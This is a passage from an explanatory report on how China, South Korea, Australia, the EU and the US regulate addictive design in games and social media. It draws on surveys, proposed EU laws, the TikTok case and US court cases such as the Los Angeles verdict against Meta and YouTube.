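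China tightened the rule in September 2021. Minors may now play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and games must check players against a national identity system. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7 percent of the time spent on its Chinese games that month, down from 6.4 percent a year earlier. The rule probably contributed to the fall, but Tencent's figure covers only accounts registered to minors. The research firm Niko Partners found that many young players were using the identities of older relatives, and the figure leaves out the time they played on those accounts.

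South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. from November 2011. Choi and colleagues (2018) examined annual national surveys of Korean teenagers from 2011 to 2015. Internet use dipped in 2012, the first full year of the curfew, then rose again, and the curfew had no meaningful effect in the later years. Teenagers could evade it by logging in with a parent's registration number, or they could play on a phone, since it exempted most mobile games. The surveys measured internet use in general, so they could not distinguish between the two. Phones were spreading fast in those years, so a law aimed at desktop computers addressed a shrinking part of the problem. The government abolished the curfew at the start of 2022 and left families to agree on hours with the game companies.

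China's present rule would do little to reduce spending, even if everyone obeyed it. If it applied to adults, it would cut Callum's 30 hours to 3, but Ruth could still spend her $400 in the first ten minutes.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has tried removing children's accounts instead of limiting their hours. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

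The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. Its report *Early days, early insights* (2026) states that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, because children can view many of these platforms without logging in. Only about 3 percent of all the children went from having an account to using no restricted platform.

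The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives a bigger drop from the same regulator, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The two figures may differ because different people answered. The regulator's first compliance report drew on a survey of 898 parents, according to Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*. Parents seem to know less about their children's use since the law began, as the share who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. If the larger drop comes from parents' answers, some of it probably reflects children who stopped telling their parents about their accounts.

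Much of the failure happened before children had any age check to evade. Half of those who still had accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children with accounts |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
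| They used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

The 12-to-16-year-olds in the focus groups for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) broadly disagreed with the ban and frequently bypassed it, and they too described patchy enforcement. A listed age of 16 may be false because the child lied when signing up years earlier.

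There are also early signs of substitution. Children told eSafety that they were using messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the law does not cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. Most reported little or no change in their well-being or in signs of problematic use. More than four in five were still on the restricted platforms, so little change is to be expected whether or not those platforms are harmful.

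The survey had no comparison group, and habits differ between December and March. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to solve this by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The law applies only to the younger group, but the two should otherwise be nearly identical, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would show the law's effect. They found no clear jump. But only 87 of their 408 remaining participants were close enough to 16 to count in the main test of daily use, and the plausible range for the difference, −92 to +83 percentage points, was too wide to rule out almost any effect.

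In Barnes and colleagues' simpler figures, daily use of social media fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over. The difference could come from the law, or from teenagers ordinarily using social media more as they get older. They mainly blame weak enforcement for the lack of a larger change.

The most interesting result may be the change in what children believed about their peers. In the regulator's survey, the share who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 percent before the law to 74.0 percent three months later. The share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. If many teenagers stay on these apps to avoid being left out, a ban could reduce that pressure even while enforcement is poor. This effect could fade once children notice that their friends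 never left. Both research teams planned to survey the same families again at the end of 2026.

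## How European law defines addictive design

The European Union has focused more on design than Australia, whose law stops children from holding accounts but leaves the feeds as they are. Still, the EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does not define addictive design. In autumn 2026, the Commission proposed two laws that would go further, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

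### Design as a systemic risk

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Article 34 requires them to assess every year the "systemic risks" that their design creates, including foreseeable harm to minors and to anyone's physical or mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, which can include changing the interface or the recommender system. The law's preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" but gives no test for recognising one.

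Infinite scroll is therefore legal in itself, but a platform breaks the law if it fails to examine the feature's effects on people properly, or if it finds a serious risk and responds with measures that don't work. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, does not have to prove that an app has made anyone ill. The company has to investigate, which makes sense because it holds the log data and the A/B tests. But the DSA doesn't state how much risk is too much, so the Commission and a company can disagree about the same figures.

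Article 28 gives children extra protection by requiring all but the smallest platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines explaining what this means (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines are not binding. Among other measures, they recommend that platforms turn off streaks, disappearing posts, read receipts, autoplay and push notifications by default for minors, and remove "persuasive design features aimed predominantly at engagement" (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*).

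The DSA's platform rules cover services that spread what their users post. That leaves out Netflix and most games, probably including Callum's and Ruth's.

### The case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) lists the features the Commission named as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. In the Commission's view, the app "rewards" users with new content, which increases the urge to keep scrolling and may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. EUbusiness' *TikTok under EU pressure over addictive design that could harm children* (2026) reports that the Commission also accused TikTok of not adequately assessing the harm this design could do to users, including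 minors and vulnerable adults.

The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also thought users could dismiss TikTok's time-management prompts too easily, and that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and promised to contest them.

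The Commission's criticism of the time-management prompts is the best supported part of its case, since TikTok's own test found that the one-hour limit cut use by only a minute and a half a day. The claim about rewards is weaker, because in experiments by Gunschera and colleagues, people who felt addicted to TikTok were no more willing to work for it than other participants.

Night-time use and frequent opening of an app are poor ways to identify individuals with a problem, but they are more useful in a risk assessment. If a company sees that a tenth of its teenage users are active at two in the morning on school nights, it has good reason to find out why, even if some of them are fine.

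A preliminary finding does not bind the company. TikTok can read the Commission's file and reply, and only a later decision can establish a breach and impose a fine. The Commission then issued preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 and about TikTok's recommendations in November.

An earlier case did end in a binding decision, without any finding of a breach. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain called TikTok Lite, which gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok withdrew the scheme and promised not to bring it back in the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made the promise legally binding. TikTok could drop the scheme easily because the rest of the app worked without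 it, but it would find it much harder to remove infinite scroll or change how it ranks videos.

### A ban for minors

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy", on 17 September 2026 (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The act would make some of the 2025 guidelines binding.

Article 9 is the main provision on addictive design. In Galissaire's summary, social media and video-sharing platforms must not operate in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". The article identifies several designs of this kind:

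- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or risk losing benefits

Under the wording "intended or likely", either intent or likely effect is enough. A regulator could argue that a late-night notification picked by an A/B test was likely to encourage excessive use, whereas a rule based on intent alone would miss it. An internal memo about getting children hooked could also be enough, even if the feature turned out not to work.

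The word "likely" is also hard to apply. Suppose autoplay leads 3 percent of an app's teenage users to use it compulsively and has no bad effect on the rest. Autoplay is then unlikely to harm any particular teenager, but in a country with a million teenage users it is almost certain to harm about 30,000. A court would probably consider the size of the affected group, and a company could use its own data to argue that the group was small.

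The act protects everyone under 18, and its design duties apply to every user unless the company has established through an age check that the user is an adult. If Ines's app has good reason to believe that she is over 15, it can let her keep her account, but it would have to give her the version with breaks until it has established that she is over 18. This would give the company a strong incentive to check her age.

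The act's age limits also depend partly on addictive design. According to Dreyer's German-language overview, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, under-15s could not open their own accounts on social networks and video platforms with certain risky features, including design that gives people incentives for heavy use. Dreyer thinks every large platform has at least one of the listed features, so the limit would apply almost everywhere. Parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with a one-hour daily cap that they could shorten but not extend. The cap is much stricter than TikTok's prompt, which teenagers could dismiss with a passcode. But it would apply to each service separately, so a child could still spend three hours a day on three apps.

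Companies that broke the rules of the EU's proposed Kids Act would face fines of up to 6 percent of turnover (Stanciuc, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, 2026). The act still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, 2026).

### An off switch for adults

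Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover adults too. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, it recognises that certain features can encourage compulsive or excessive use. These features include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI systems. Article 17 would mainly require companies to let users switch such features off.

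| | Digital Services Act | KIDS Act, Article 9 | Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed | Proposed |
| Who is protected | All users of the largest platforms, and minors on most others | Under-18s, and users not shown to be adults | All consumers |
| What happens to the features | The company must reduce the risk | Ban | Users can switch them off |
| Test | Actual or foreseeable harm | Intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use | Can encourage compulsive or excessive use |

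Other parts of the proposed Digital Fairness Act strengthen Article 17. Consumer law protects people's decisions about transactions, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as such a decision. Ines therefore makes a protected decision each time she keeps watching, although she never pays. Article 29 would ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines the act's digital rules, so a company could not hide the switch five menus deep. The Commission could also update Article 17 without a new law.

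### Who should have to act

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies deliberately test and profit from. The Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

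The choice of default could matter more than anything else in the article. Meta found when it hid like counts that far more people accept a default than choose the same setting themselves. If the same were true of infinite scroll, turning it off by default would affect dozens of times as many people as offering a switch to turn it off. It may not be, because people probably care more about how their feed scrolls than about like counts.

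In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to require an opt-in. This is weak evidence of what consumers in general want, because people choose whether to answer a consultation and the figure leaves out everyone who opposed action. The Netflix experiment gives the Commission some support. About half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and an opt-in rule would let them do so.

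Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of what happened with cookie banners. Companies made refusing cookies so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules, and the annoyance became an argument for weakening them. Confusing switches for autoplay and streaks could have the same result. Article 29 might prevent the worst of this if regulators enforced it quickly.

Commentators also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. When a practice targets vulnerable people, authorities can judge it by its effect on them instead of on the average consumer. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal would extend this protection to people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion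 and loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and ordinary late-night tiredness may not be grave enough to qualify.

The Commission estimates that the whole act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Any such figure depends on how much of their screen time people did not want, which economists can estimate only roughly. Much of that time may have been well spent.

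### Whether the law needs a new category

Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* concedes that this argument has "surface appeal" because the DSA already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and consumer law bans misleading practices.

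Some of the industry's critics agree that existing law reaches addictive design. Esposito and Ferreira argue that what they call hyper-engaging dark patterns are already unlawful in the EU, even though they are very common. This supports the companies' view that existing law applies, but it would also mean that many popular apps are breaking that law now. A general ban may still not be enough, because a regulator must build a complicated case against each design, and companies can keep using it in the meantime. Existing law also has a gap, since the DSA's duties on systemic risk don't apply to an ordinary game.

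The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, calls addictive design "made-up" and says no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction (ITIF, 2026). He adds that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

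Grady is right that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. But a law can protect people's sleep or control over their time without classing them as ill, and researchers can show by experiment that autoplay prolongs viewing without diagnosing anyone. The complaint about the wording is harder to answer. "Compulsive" at least describes a loss of control that researchers have tried to measure. "Excessive" needs a standard, which could be the number of hours, the harm that follows or what the user intended. Callum's thirty hours are excessive if the standard is the number of hours, but not if it is what the user intended.

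European politicians have not used these terms consistently either. In a December 2023 resolution, the European Parliament applied "manipulative design", "addictive design" and "behavioural design" to the same features, those that lead to "behaviour-related risks and harms". This wording conflates manipulation with harm, which is a separate complaint.

"Persuasive design" might be a fairer name, because it describes the designer's aim and makes no medical claim, but it is too broad for a ban. A ban on persuasive design would cover Fogg's heart-rate monitor and any app that reminds people to take their medicine. The 2025 guidelines use the term, and the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* refers to "persuasive technologies" alongside addictive design. The guidelines narrow it to features aimed mainly at engagement. That test works for notifications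 but not for a comedy or a game, because customers are mostly paying for something that holds their attention.

### Infinite scroll, a streak and a well-made game

Infinite scroll, which Article 17 names, is the easiest case under that article. If being named is enough, a regulator would only have to show that the app scrolls without interruption and has no working switch. If the regulator must also prove that the particular feed can encourage compulsive or excessive use, it would need stronger evidence, such as an A/B test in which people with page breaks stopped sooner and were glad they did. The change in the burden of proof that Albert and colleagues propose would then help the regulator, because the company is the most likely to have run such a test.

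Suppose that switching off infinite scroll divides Ines's feed into pages of ten videos, and that she has a one-in-five chance of stopping at the end of each page. Her average night would fall from 360 videos to about 50, or from three hours to about 25 minutes. But if she can turn infinite scroll back on with one tap at midnight, she may do so when she is tired. She would be better protected if changes to the setting took effect the next day, like changes to the limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

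An app that lets users turn off a feature could still break Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or "materially distort" their economic behaviour. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether this applies to features covered by Article 17, and wants the text to make that clear. To bring a case under Article 10, a regulator would have to show how the design affects people's decisions, and proof that users can't turn the feature off would be irrelevant.

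The language app's streak also appears to fall under Article 17, although many learners want it. A switch suits this case well because learners who like the streak can keep it and those who dread it can turn it off. The regulator would need to check whether turning it off erases the count, since a learner with a 200-day streak would then suffer the loss that they kept coming back to avoid. The app could prevent this by hiding or freezing the number. Under the KIDS Act, a social media app could not offer minors a streak that pressed them to return in this way, even if they liked it.

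A well-made game is the hardest case, because what holds Callum's attention is mostly the game itself and the company of his friends. A regulator could not order a switch that made the fights less exciting. It could examine individual features, such as a weekly reward that players earn only as a group, and ask whether they can encourage compulsive or excessive play. To show that the reward does, the regulator would need more than the number of hours Callum plays. It would need evidence such as many players logging on for the reward when they would rather not, or playing less and not missing the reward when they can turn it off.

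## How American courts and states treat addictive design

A European regulator would need evidence about players in general to act against the weekly reward in Callum's game. In the United States, the best-known case about addictive design depended on whether one young woman could convince a jury that Instagram and YouTube had injured her. The country has no general federal law on addictive design, so plaintiffs rely mostly on older rules about negligence, deception and public nuisance, while some states have written new laws for children's feeds.

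### Suing over the product

Two laws protect platforms from most lawsuits about what appears on them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. The First Amendment protects a company's own editorial choices, such as which posts to remove. A parent therefore usually can't sue a platform over harmful videos their child saw there.

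Plaintiffs try to avoid both laws by treating the app as a badly designed product:

1. The company has a duty to design its app with reasonable care, as a carmaker does with a car.
2. It chose features that it knew, or should have known, would lead some children to use the app compulsively.
3. It neither made those features safer nor warned families about them.
4. The features, rather than any particular post, were a substantial cause of the plaintiff's injury.

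Plaintiffs can also bring a separate claim for failure to warn. A medicine may be worth selling despite a side effect, but its maker still has to disclose it. The claim is useful against platforms because a company can add a warning without changing any posts.

The model for these cases is *Lemmon v. Snap*. Parents sued after their sons died in a high-speed car crash, arguing that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not block the suit, because the parents were suing over Snap's own filter.

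Section 230 is harder to apply to infinite scroll, because the feature delivers other people's posts and keeps users scrolling only if those posts interest them. In 2023, two judges in California reached different conclusions. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, held that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds and engagement-driven algorithms, but not claims about weak parental controls or accounts that are hard to delete. She also let failure-to-warn claims proceed. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state cases in Los Angeles, allowed negligence claims about features such as infinite scroll, reasoning that the features could cause harm whatever the posts contained.

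### Is ranking design or content?

Ranking is the hardest feature to classify because requiring a platform to change its ranking also requires it to show different posts. When X's formula gives less weight to replies, a post about repairing a chair moves above an insult about furniture. But the formula contains no opinion about furniture and would apply to posts about football in the same way.

Courts have described ranking in at least three ways.

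| Court | How it described ranking | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, 2024 | TikTok's own speech | Section 230 doesn't protect it, but the First Amendment might |
| Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Part of publishing users' posts | Section 230 blocks the claim |
| Judge Edward Davila, 2026 | A prediction that carries no message | The First Amendment probably doesn't protect it |

Davila ruled in a challenge to California's feed law, in which the companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*. That 2024 Supreme Court decision treated content moderation as protected expression but left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, since barring posts about self-harm is a value judgment. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects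 back to users their own perceived interests". A platform shows cat videos, for example, because software predicts that the user will watch them, regardless of its directors' views.

Feeds influence their users as well as reflecting their preferences. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed and what policies they favoured. But the legal question is whether a feed expresses a message on its owner's behalf, and it may influence users without doing so.

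A bigger problem for Davila's distinction is that real formulas mix prediction with judgment. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it considered trashy, and Facebook stopped using predicted comments to promote political posts. Both are judgments about what deserves an audience, and they affect the same score as the predictions. If the law protects those judgments but not the predictions, a court may have to decide which parts of a single score are protected.

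### The Los Angeles trial

The plaintiff, identified in court as KGM or Kaley, was 20 at trial. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her suit alleged that social media had caused addiction, anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts, according to So (2026), *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

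Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They argued that autoplay could lead people to use the platforms longer and less intentionally, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They also showed jurors internal documents. In one exchange, a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and described the staff as "basically pushers", and Google documents likened some of the company's products to a casino. Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found that parental supervision made little difference to teenagers' control over their use.

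The survey is more useful evidence than the joke about pushers because it bears on whether Meta could reasonably expect parents to solve the problem. The joke shows only that someone at the company had thought of the comparison. Even so, the survey can't show what would have happened if parents had supervised more, because parents may supervise a child more when the child is already struggling.

Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, testified for Kaley that social media acts like a drug and that teenagers' brains are less able to restrain impulses. Meta's lawyers replied that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists, and pointed to evidence in Kaley's medical records of a difficult home life. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from problematic use, and said that a day on which Kaley had spent 16 hours on Instagram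 sounded like problematic use.

Neither diagnostic manual lists social media addiction, so Mosseri had a point about the word. But the companies could owe Kaley damages without any such diagnosis. For each company, the jury had to decide four main questions:

1. Was the company negligent in how it designed or ran its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley?
3. Did the company fail to warn adequately of a danger to minors that it knew about or should have known about?
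4. Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud?

Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but does not have to be the only cause. So Kaley could win even if the jurors believed her home life had caused much of the harm. The judge told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

YouTube argued that it was a video service, not social media. It also said that Kaley had averaged only about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Such low use is a strong objection to blaming Shorts for her condition, but it does not rule out an effect from autoplay on longer videos.

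On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It also recommended $3 million in punitive damages because it found malice, oppression or fraud.

Both companies asked for a new trial or for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, in which a judge sets aside a verdict that the evidence can't legally support. Kuhl refused in June. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), Meta says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July. Higher courts can now decide whether Kuhl was right to let a jury consider infinite scroll.

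### New Mexico's pollution theory

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. Because the case covered exploitation as well as compulsive use, the penalty was not for addictive design alone.

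In the second phase, the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, considered whether Meta was a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with the community's health or safety. He compared its platforms to factories, and the psychological harm to children to pollution. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, which is for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

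He also ordered warnings, hidden like counts and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Ines watches three hours a day, so a teenager with her habits would reach the limit only at the end of a 30-day month. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations. He reasoned that competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would harm the company, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). There is some evidence that users would move to competitors. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, they shifted some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. This is a good reason to regulate the whole industry at once, which a judge in a case against one company can't do.

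In a case about a different issue, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading Facebook users about matters such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

### The states' settlement and the school districts

In August 2026 a group of states took Meta to trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. The states proposed a penalty of $1.4 trillion, which the judge called "unreasonable", and Meta estimated $4 million, which she said was "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*).

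About a week after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes Meta promised for children, including a "hard cap" on daily time, pauses, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on like counts. A hard cap would go further than TikTok's one-hour limit, which teenagers could dismiss. The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether the states' accusations were true.

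School districts are suing over their own costs, such as counselling for distressed students. Sanganeria (2026), in *California school districts seek money, changes to social media apps in lawsuits*, reported in July that districts including Los Angeles Unified wanted money and redesigned apps from companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok. A district has more to prove than Kaley did, because it must show that the design harmed its students and that this harm, rather than the pandemic or poverty, raised its spending.

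Meta appealed on Section 230 to try to stop the federal cases before trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the Section 230 question and let about 2,400 suits continue, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court treated Section 230 as a possible defence against liability but not as immunity from being sued. Companies must therefore usually go through a trial before they can appeal on this point, which gives them a reason to settle.

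### Why game companies are harder to sue

Families have also sued game companies, including Activision, Epic Games and Roblox, for allegedly designing games to addict children. Section 230 offers less protection to a company that makes its own game, because it covers only content that other people provide. The First Amendment offers such a company more protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech, like books and films, and the features that hold a player's attention are often part of the work itself.

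In 2025 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a suit against several game companies, on First Amendment grounds. A federal judicial panel had earlier combined the social media suits before one judge, but in 2024 it refused to do the same for the game-addiction suits because the games and companies differed too much. Families who sue separately have to pay for their own experts and search through company documents.

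A suit about Callum's game would face the First Amendment problem directly, because his complaint could hardly avoid the fights and the story. Ruth's random draws are easier to separate from the puzzles, but players who sue over loot boxes have had trouble showing a loss. In 2022 a federal judge in California dismissed *Coffee v. Google*, partly because the players had received the virtual currency they paid for. Public authorities can bring other kinds of claims. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement over *Genshin Impact* was based on deception and children's privacy. In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve, which runs the Steam store, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling. Valve's loot boxes are easier to compare to gambling than Ruth's draws because players can resell the prizes for money.

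### "Addictive" as a legal label for personalised feeds

New York and California regulate feeds by how they choose posts, without having to prove that a feed harms anyone. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, define an "addictive feed" broadly as one that selects or orders users' posts using information about the user or their device. Platforms need a parent's consent to show such a feed to a minor. New York also restricts notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., while California limits minors to an hour a day of them by default.

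An inspector can apply this definition by checking what data goes into the ranking, without measuring compulsive use. But it puts some feeds in surprising categories:

| Feed | "Addictive" by law? |
|---|---|
| Ranks posts by how long this user will probably watch | Yes |
| Uses past behaviour to predict which posts this user will call worth their time | Yes |
| Shows the newest posts from followed accounts, with infinite scroll and autoplay | No |

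The definition therefore does not distinguish a feed built to satisfy users from one built to prolong their sessions, and it does not cover infinite scroll. The Facebook experiment gives the states some support, since people with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the site, though perhaps only because that feed was duller.

Ines could keep her personalised feed in either state, but the app might have to check that she is an adult. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), New York's rules require companies to offer a way to check age without government identification and restrict what they do with the information.

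The companies mainly object that the laws restrict speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues instead in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts. New York's exemptions for followed accounts and searches weaken this argument, because a teenager could still find any post by looking for it. But they don't fully answer it, since people can't search for music or a community they have never heard of.

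As of early December 2026, both states' laws face challenges in court:

- **California, SB 976:** Davila refused to block the law on 5 August and again later that month. Google, Meta and TikTok have asked the Ninth Circuit to block it. In its October brief, California called personalised feeds "habit-forming" and "addictive" (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)).
- **California, AB 1709:** This newer law bars companies from offering minors addictive feeds and other addictive features. Meta, Google and TikTok sued over it in November, largely repeating the arguments that Davila had rejected, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.
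- **New York, SAFE for Kids Act:** The rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked a federal court on 23 November to block them.

NetChoice is also challenging a separate New York law that requires warning labels on platforms with potentially addictive features. It argues that the state can't force companies to deliver its message. A court has blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. Companies could owe damages for failing to warn families even if the state can't dictate a warning label.

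### What a verdict can establish

The Los Angeles jury found that two companies were negligent and that their negligence contributed substantially to one person's harm. On the negligence claim, jurors only had to think this more likely than not. They judged each platform as a whole, so their answers can't show whether infinite scroll, autoplay or notifications caused the harm.

One person's case can't show how often a design harms people. Suppose 4 percent of teenagers without an app become depressed in a given year, compared with 5 percent of otherwise similar teenagers who use it. One in five of the depressed users would have been well without the app, but the percentages can't show which ones. A jury deciding one girl's case can use personal evidence, such as whether her mood improved when her parents took her phone away. It could correctly find that the app harmed her even if most users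 were unaffected.

Kaley's case was a test case, not a random sample of users, and other juries don't have to follow its verdict. Public opinion may also affect the outcome of other trials. When the court in Oakland picked jurors for the states' trial, no candidate would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children (Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*). Such jurors can still judge the evidence fairly, but they are harder for a company to persuade.

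Trials are better at showing what companies knew. Lawyers can demand internal research that outside scientists never see, and can question executives under oath. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, a higher standard of proof than for negligence. The jury's finding on punitive damages is therefore stronger evidence about the companies' conduct than about how addictive their apps are.

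If an appeals court overturns the verdict because of Section 230, it will have ruled on who can be sued without deciding whether Instagram harmed Kaley. The internal documents would still be evidence of what the companies knew.
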